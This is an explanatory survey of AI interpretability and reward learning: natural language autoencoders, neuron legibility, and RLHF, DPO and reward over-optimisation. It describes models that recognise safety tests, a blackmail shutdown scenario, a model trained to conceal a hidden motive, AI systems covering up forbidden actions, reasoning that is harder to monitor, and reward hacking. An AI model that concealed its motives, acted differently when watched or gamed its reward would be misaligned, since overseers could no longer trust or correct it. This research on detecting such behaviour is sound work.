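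A more important use is detecting when a model recognises a safety test. Models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test, but they may represent this in their activations without writing it. In one test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined and wrote nothing about being tested, but an NLA explanation included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

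Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how often responses showed signs of test awareness. The team took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if at least one explanation referred to a test. The method found signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, and in 16% of responses on a test of destructive actions while coding. In real conversations on claude.ai, the figure was under 1%.

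The researchers couldn't check these figures directly, because nobody can observe what the model represents. Instead they changed conditions that should raise or lower test awareness. When they pushed the activations towards or away from a known direction for test awareness, the NLA measure moved the same way. They also rewrote prompts from 11 tests to sound more like real requests, and the measure fell or stayed the same on every test, although several differences were too small to mean much.

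All this makes the gap between tests and real use credible, but not the exact percentages. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding conversations, and both were about designing tests. In the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model's output stated it outright. Even explanations of tokens next to such a statement could omit it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare situations.

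### An audit with a planted motive

The team also tested NLAs on a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. The researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models. The supposed study listed 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal why. An AI agent then investigated the model, and succeeded if it discovered that known reward-model biases caused the odd behaviour.

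Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without them, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. In earlier versions of this exercise, success depended on finding the incriminating documents. Auditors can't count on finding such documents in practice, because a real hidden motive may not come from any identifiable set of them.

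An agent with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. When agents could search just the part of the training data that held the invented documents, they found the documents easily and the NLA didn't help. The verbaliser was also a copy of the altered model, so it could have mentioned the Oxford study from its own memory rather than from the activations. But NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases and not the idea of reward-model bias that linked them. This counts against that explanation because it shows that the verbaliser's output depended on which activations it received.

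### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad claims about the topic were right more often than specific ones, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for several nearby tokens. False claims about the input are easy to catch by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning may look just as plausible, and there is no text to check it against.

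With more training, the reconstruction score rose, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same and the writing got worse. The explanations did become more informative on tests with known answers, though on one test the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. Reconstruction had already proved an unreliable guide for sparse autoencoders. It seems more useful here, but it still doesn't measure whether the explanations are true.

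NLAs also use a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for one open model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 advanced chips. The finished verbaliser writes about 500 tokens to explain the activations at a single token, so applying it to every token is impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A linear probe uses little enough computation to run on everything a chatbot writes, but someone has to decide in advance what it should detect. An NLA suits an investigator who has one strange transcript and doesn't know what to look for.

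### Cammarata's case for neurons

Cammarata now rejects the view he helped to create. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, he revisits Inception v1, the image classifier he had studied with Chris Olah at OpenAI. Its neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars had become the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. On this reading, the neuron responds to a single feature, which researchers had described badly.

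Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition, in which a car detector fed into several neurons that otherwise detected dogs. He and Olah had concluded that the network stored the car feature across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for superposition.

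Almost nobody could interpret the last layer of Inception v1. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design and says weak tools made the problem worse. He retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several.

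He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, have one main function. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole. About another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, his project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model, even by its most generous measure.

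He argues that much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons that begin to detect related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the patterns it detects are unrelated.

If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network's own parts instead of first training another network to find hidden features. He hopes that AI agents will do much of this work, proposing explanations of neurons and circuits and running experiments to test them on a scale people could not manage. This work would be incremental and easy to divide up, so the reframing would matter mainly because it made the work possible.

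### Objections and early tests

*Media Monitor* also reports objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch and said that it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that he was not offering a full solution, and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

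Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are compatible because they measure different things. Someone might know that one neuron responds to the *Titanic* and another to steam engines without knowing how thousands of such neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata also writes that the 90% depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how many of a neuron's weaker responses one includes, and that nobody should treat it as precise.

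People find patterns in random directions about as often as in real neurons, so a plausible description of a neuron is weak evidence until it predicts something.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) address this problem more directly in Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They compared neurons with random directions and tested whether descriptions could predict when neurons fire. They also measured how many neurons a model needs at once. For each token in one open model, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that the model had selected, and set the rest to zero. The model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%, but an average can hide large failures on rare inputs, which are the ones that safety researchers worry about.

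The result also came from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a researcher writing as inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each token grew about twentyfold, because the largest model has many more neurons. Explaining one prediction therefore involves far more neurons in a large model, even if each one is clear.

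Other evidence supports Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

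The two sides of the dispute may partly be describing different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that features overlap in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. She reasons that the stream needs compression much more because all the layers share it, and that overlap everywhere would create too much noise. If she is right, neurons could be legible even though features overlap in the stream, and NLAs, which read the stream, would still be useful.

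### What would settle it

If neurons are in superposition, circuits should contain many cases in which a network spreads a concept over unrelated neurons and a later neuron recovers it. Finding a good number of these would count heavily against Cammarata's view, and a thorough search that found none would support it.

The audit of the altered Haiku model would be a good test of whether legible neurons make AI safer. Researchers could give an agent descriptions of the model's neurons but no training data, and see whether it beat the 12% to 15% success rate that agents achieved with NLAs. They would need to write the descriptions without knowing the hidden motive, and to give other agents descriptions of random directions for comparison. If nearly every neuron had a clear description and the agents still didn't beat that rate, Potts would be right that legible neurons don't make the hard problems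 easier.

Another test would use inputs unlike those on which researchers based the descriptions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a commenter writing as testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field set out to anticipate problems, including in new situations. The commenter also notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether Goodfire's methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

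This research has already attracted commercial interest without such tests. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

While Cammarata was arguing that a full account of a network might be within reach, Anthropic was moving away from that goal. In the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had mainly tried to break models down into understandable components and describe how these produce behaviour. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

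The team now focuses on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise, without requiring a complete list of a model's parts.

Lindsey's reasons have more to do with what models now do than with any judgment of the old programme. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, monitoring has to rely more on activations. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to find out quickly what the model was representing when it acted.

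The team's newer tools suit this purpose, including the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In the October 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that filters out activations that give poor readings and more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Research on neurons also continues at Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap did their study in its fellowship programme and used the J-lens to read what each neuron contributed.

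## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Reward modelling affects what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more likely. This works well for video games, where the score can serve as the reward. Training a robot to scramble an egg this way is much harder, because somebody first has to write a formula that turns the robot's sensor readings into a reward. A simple formula may give high rewards to behaviour that nobody wanted.

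Most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, though few could write a formula for scoring one. Programs can also learn by imitating demonstrations, but a person can't easily demonstrate how to control a machine with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of practice, so people can't score every attempt by hand. With reward modelling, people judge only a small sample of attempts, and a model trained on their judgements scores the rest.

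### The Bradley-Terry model

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give each a consistent mark. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented a model that turns such choices into scores, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. If two answers have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

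If the two rewards are equal, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the chances. Chess ratings use the same formula in different units, with a reward difference of 1 corresponding to about 174 rating points.

To make a reward model, researchers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers for which they know people's choices, using the loss

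$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

The loss is low when the model gives the chosen answer a much higher reward than the rejected one. If the chosen answer's reward is higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it is lower by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training raises it relative to the rejected answer's reward about three times as strongly as in the first case. After training on enough pairs, the model can also score answers that nobody has compared.

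### A backflip from 900 comparisons

According to *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), early attempts to teach programs through human feedback date to the 1990s. In 2009 a system called TAMER learned a reward function from people's scores of its actions, but only on tasks simple enough to learn quickly. Akrour and colleagues used comparisons in 2012 and 2014, with rewards built from hand-coded features. Wilson and colleagues compared short stretches of behaviour in 2012, but a program supplied the preferences instead of a person.

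In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the same basic approach with deep neural networks, which need no hand-coded features. Their program repeatedly selected two video clips of its own behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person chose the better one. They trained a reward model on these choices while training the program to score highly on the current reward model. Because people make mistakes even when a choice is obvious, they assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random.

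They first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the program. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the program nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 comparisons. Results on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. With human feedback, the program never got past the first level of Q\*bert, but it beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the driving game Enduro because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

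In the best-known demonstration, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, a task for which no reward formula existed, using 900 comparisons that took them less than an hour. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its surroundings. An Atari run cost about $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing, so reducing the amount of feedback further would not have saved much money.

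The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, the result was sometimes an early case of reward hacking, in which the program learned to avoid losing points in the table-tennis game Pong but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

### Summaries and instructions

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues used the method to train language models. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits them with formalising many of the terms still in use. However, their labellers and researchers judged quality differently, and the finished model wrote summaries that the labellers liked but the researchers thought were fairly poor.

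Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked much more closely with their labellers, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback. The labellers compared 64,832 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The team trained a reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train a summariser to maximise

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

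Here $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary and $r$ the reward model's score. $\pi$ is the probability that the summariser produces that summary, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before reinforcement learning began. If training makes a summary ten times as likely, the penalty is $2.3\beta$. The penalty keeps the summariser's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. This limits over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls.

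People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), trained on human feedback, to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. Part of the advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their win rate by about five percentage points, but the larger of the two feedback models still beat the human summaries about 65% of the time.

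OpenAI then applied the same method to whatever prompts its customers wrote. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet and often ignored instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the first stage of training, which used about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine of the model's answers, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. The last stage, reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on these rankings, used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

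Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The test prompts came from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

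Better prompting achieved some of this gain without any training. Giving GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples reduced InstructGPT's win rate against it from 85% to 71%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, those rates correspond to reward differences of 1.7 and 0.9, so the prompt closed roughly half the gap.

The reward model predicted the choices of the labellers whose comparisons it was trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with human values in general.

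### AI labels in place of human ones

Human comparisons are expensive, and it is hard to tell from tens of thousands of them what a developer is training a model to do. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels for harmful content with 16 short written principles. One was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

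In the first stage, Anthropic's researchers gave a model prompts designed to get harmful answers, then had it criticise and rewrite its answers according to a randomly chosen principle. They trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model produced two answers to each prompt, and another language model chose between them according to a principle. The team used 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The rest of the process was ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

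People judged the new model less harmful than one trained with human labels for both qualities. But the test did not isolate the effect of changing the source of the labels. The older human labels had probably rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", while raters in the new test were told to prefer answers that explained an objection. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the change in what counted as a good answer.

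In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of feedback more directly. They trained the same small model with each and had people judge the results against a baseline trained with neither.

| Test | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers judged harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |

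The small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The AI labeller was much larger than the model in training, so it may have passed on some of its greater ability. But when the labeller was the same size as the model, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time.

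AI labellers have their own biases. Smaller ones especially tended to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues showed them every pair in both orders and averaged the results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's textbook, describes later work on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones.

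### Training without a separate reward model

RLHF requires developers to train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning, which can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single, simpler training stage can pursue the same objective. Their derivation starts from a known result. For any reward $r$, the model that gets the highest average of the penalised reward $R$ above is

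$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible answers, equally likely at first, with rewards of 1 and 0. The better answer's probability rises to 73% if $\beta = 1$, and to 88% if $\beta = 0.5$, which penalises change less.

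The formula is useless as it stands, because nobody can add up every possible answer to find $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round to express the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one:

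$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. If training has doubled one answer's probability and halved the other's, the implied preference for the first is 80% when $\beta = 1$, but only 53% when $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from its starting point to fit the same comparisons.

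With GPT-4 as the judge, summaries from direct preference optimisation (DPO) beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard reinforcement learning. People preferred DPO's summaries to those from reinforcement learning 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

DPO appeared in May 2023, but Lambert recalls no clearly influential model that used it until that autumn. The models that made it popular depended on the discovery that training worked better with smaller adjustments at each step. DPO became a standard method for groups that could not afford full RLHF, although Lambert reports that reinforcement learning has continued to do better where performance matters most. DPO was an elegant theoretical step, but it was mainly a cheaper way to do something already possible.

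### Where the jump was

The conceptual jump came in 2017, if it came at any single point. The formula was already 65 years old, and earlier researchers had learned rewards from human comparisons. Christiano and colleagues described their main contribution as scaling this approach up to deep reinforcement learning. The combination still counts as a conceptual jump in the sense used here, because it made it possible to teach complex behaviour that nobody could specify. It also depended on recent progress elsewhere, since deep reinforcement learning had first been used to play Atari games only a few years before.

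The public saw the effect five years later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI said when it announced ChatGPT that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. InstructGPT had followed the method used earlier to train models to write summaries. Most of the work between the backflip and ChatGPT was applying the method to larger models and more kinds of tasks, and managing labellers better. The method would have looked like a sudden breakthrough to someone who first noticed it in 2022, but researchers had been building on it for several years.

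Nobody can calculate how many years scaling alone would have taken to produce this improvement. A win rate depends on which model researchers choose as the opponent, so the published rates do not form a trend. The comparison with a model over 100 times larger doesn't give an estimate in years either, because, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, making a language model bigger doesn't in itself make it better at following instructions.

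### An advance in alignment or in usability

RLHF is arguably the largest practical advance in alignment so far. Christiano and colleagues wanted to reduce the risk that AI systems would pursue objectives at odds with people's values, and the method they developed became part of how companies train leading models, including Claude and Llama. It also reduced fabrication on tasks where an answer should use only the information supplied. InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

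The opposing view is that RLHF mainly made products usable. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe its effect as making language models "easier to use and more effective". InstructGPT's safety gains were smaller than its gains in helpfulness. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, and showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias. The labellers had prioritised helpfulness during training.

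Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model trained only on comparisons for helpfulness became more harmful during training, probably because it grew more willing to help with dangerous requests. RLHF can therefore make a model safer or more dangerous, depending on what the labellers reward.

Some researchers went further and argued that this kind of training is superficial. The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from its initial training on text, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use. If so, a small set of good example answers should be enough. Many companies doubted at the time that they needed RLHF. Lambert thinks later experience proved these doubts wrong, since the companies that adopted RLHF early ended up ahead and further training has produced large gains in reasoning. He also argues that style matters a lot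 in a tool meant to convey information.

The two views are more compatible than they sound. A chatbot that ignores its user's instructions is misaligned in a plain sense, and fixing that made it both better aligned and easier to sell. RLHF largely solved the problem of getting behaviour that people can recognise but not specify, but it depends on people being able to recognise that behaviour. Stiennon and colleagues warned that more powerful systems would probably make subtler and more dangerous mistakes than inventing a detail in a summary. A labeller who misses a mistake may reward it. RLHF can also harm a model's calibration.

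### Rubrics and written reasoning

By 2026 developers had several ways to get more careful judgements than a single number from a reward model. One is a rubric, which lists criteria for a particular prompt, whereas a constitution applies the same principles to every conversation. A language model can write the rubric and give each criterion a weight. For a question about insomnia, the rubric might give 8 points for recommending a regular waking time, 5 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for staying under 200 words. An answer that meets the first two criteria but is too long gets 13 points out of 15, and that fraction can serve as the reward.

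Rubrics split a vague judgement into smaller ones that a grader can make more consistently. According to Lambert, developers have used them to train models to follow instructions and to write research reports and other long texts. A person or model still has to choose the right criteria, and an answer gets no credit for good qualities that the rubric leaves out.

Another approach is to have the judge reason in writing before it gives a verdict. A generative reward model can do this because it is a language model that writes its assessment as text, whereas a conventional reward model outputs only a number. Bai and colleagues tried an early form of this in 2022 by telling the labelling model to think step by step before it chose. With this instruction, large models picked the better answer noticeably more often on 438 test comparisons. Lee and colleagues likewise found that written reasoning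 consistently brought AI labels closer to human ones.

Reasoning first led the labelling model to give its chosen answer a probability near 100%, even when the choice was close. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

A language model can also score answers directly during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. Lee and colleagues had a language model rate each answer from 1 to 10 and averaged the possible ratings by probability, so an even split between 7 and 8 counted as 7.5. This avoids a problem with conventional reward models, which become outdated as training makes the answers less like the ones they learned from. People preferred summaries produced with direct scoring 60% of the time over those produced with a reward model trained on the same language model's labels. But the scoring model has to run on every answer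 throughout training, which takes more computation if it is large.

Developers also use reward models specific to reasoning problems. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution will reach the right answer. A process reward model scores each step, often as correct, neutral or incorrect, so it can penalise a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

For many problems in mathematics and programming, a simple program can check the result, so no learned reward is necessary. Lambert and colleagues named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2024, and DeepSeek R1 made it famous soon afterwards. According to Lambert, most of the innovation has since moved to this approach. But R1's last stage of training still combined automatic checks with reward models based on preferences, because no program can check whether an answer to an open-ended question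 is helpful.

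## Keeping a learned reward from being gamed

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the people who set the reward wanted. The program that played endless rallies in Pong did this, as does a chatbot that pads its answers because its reward model scores long ones highly. Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model can match people's judgments on nearly every answer in its training data and still fail once another model is trained hard to score well on it.

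### Where the errors come from

A reward model's score is partly true quality and partly error. Suppose both vary around an average of zero, follow bell curves and are unrelated to each other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that an answer with a score of $s$ then has an average true quality of

$$s \times \frac{V_{\text{quality}}}{V_{\text{quality}} + V_{\text{error}}}$$

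where each $V$ is a variance, a measure of how widely something varies. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an average quality of only 2, because picking high scores also picks lucky errors. But a higher score still means higher quality on average. Random error of this kind makes progress slower than it looks without making the answers worse.

The answers get worse only if the reward model's errors grow during training. A reward model learns from comparisons between ordinary answers, and the longer of these may usually be better. Training can then push a chatbot towards answers far longer than any in the comparisons. Extra length no longer helps there, but the reward model keeps scoring longer answers higher. Gao and colleagues think this drift away from the kinds of answers the reward model learned from causes most of the decline in quality. It resembles an attack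 on an image classifier, which also searches for inputs that a network handles badly.

A capable enough model might also manipulate its reward deliberately. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

### A large model in place of people

To see when quality starts to fall, researchers must measure true quality throughout training, but asking people each time would cost too much. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model came from the InstructGPT project and had 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

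The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling has the language model write $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

For both methods, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new answers. Best-of-$n$ has a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9. The formulas use $d$, the square root of the divergence, which is 2.4 in this case.

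The small reward model's score kept rising with $d$, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $R$ is the improvement over the starting model. The constant $a$ sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and $b$ how quickly the errors catch up. The slope of the curve is $a - 2bd$, so the peak comes at $d = a/2b$ and has a height of $a^2/4b$.

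With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$. At $d = 10$ it is back to zero, and beyond that the answers are worse than if nobody had optimised anything. Halving $b$ to 0.05 doubles both figures, to a peak of 5 at $d = 10$. (These constants are only for illustration. Reaching $d = 5$ by this method would take about 200 billion answers to each prompt.)

For reinforcement learning, the best fit was $R = d\,(a - b \log d)$, with different constants. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model for the same gain, so $d$ is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tested it on up to 60,000.

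### What size and data changed

Results improved smoothly with larger reward models, with no sign of a size at which the problem would suddenly go away. In reinforcement learning, $a$ stayed about the same whatever the reward model's size, while $b$ shrank roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but training on four times as many new comparisons helped substantially. A larger language model gained less from optimisation. Its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence, although Gao and colleagues had expected a larger model to exploit the reward model sooner. They tested only two sizes of language model.

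They could not find a neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one after repeating the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In simplified form, the largest gain available is

$$\text{gain} \approx c\,\sqrt{\min(K,\ \log M)}$$

where $K = d^2$ is the divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $c$ a constant. Up to a point, moving further from the starting model pays off. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the comparisons hold no more information to exploit, and further optimisation risks making things worse.

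Because of the logarithm, adding data increases the gain slowly. To double the gain, a developer would have to quadruple $\log M$, going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues compare the task to choosing the best item from a random collection using noisy comparisons. The best item improves slowly as the collection grows, just as the tallest of a million people is not much taller than the tallest of a thousand.

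Both experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so they leave out the errors that real labellers can make when they misjudge what they are looking at. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model that copied its labellers perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour.

### Penalties, fresh comparisons and ensembles

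The standard precaution is to penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point, as OpenAI did when it trained models to write summaries. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early. It kept the model from going far past the point where true reward peaked, but did not raise that peak. They caution that this result may depend on the details of their training setup.

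Developers can also collect new comparisons as the answers change, so that the reward model is trained on the kind of answer it now scores. If training covers the same total distance in $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, Gao and colleagues' formula implies an extra gain of $b\,d \log k$. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.1$ and $d = 5$, four rounds would raise the true reward from 4.2 to 4.9. Gao and colleagues derived this gain under simplifying assumptions and did not test it, but the Pong experiment had already shown that training can go wrong when the comparisons stop too soon.

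An ensemble scores each answer with several separately trained reward models and gives less credit when their scores differ. A developer might use the lowest score, so that a bad answer scores well only if every model overrates it. Aouad and colleagues cite work by several groups in which ensembles or similarly cautious scoring reduced over-optimisation. The models can still share a mistake, particularly if they were trained on the same comparisons. If the labellers favoured long answers, all the models probably will too.

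Methods such as DPO, which do not train a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that their quality also rises and then falls. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning surprisingly well. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality, but did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

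### Choosing a better reward model

Developers want to know whether a reward model is good before spending money on training with it. RewardBench, the first widely used test, gave reward models pairs of answers and counted how often they scored the better one higher. As reward models improved, the test stopped being a useful guide. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used for training.

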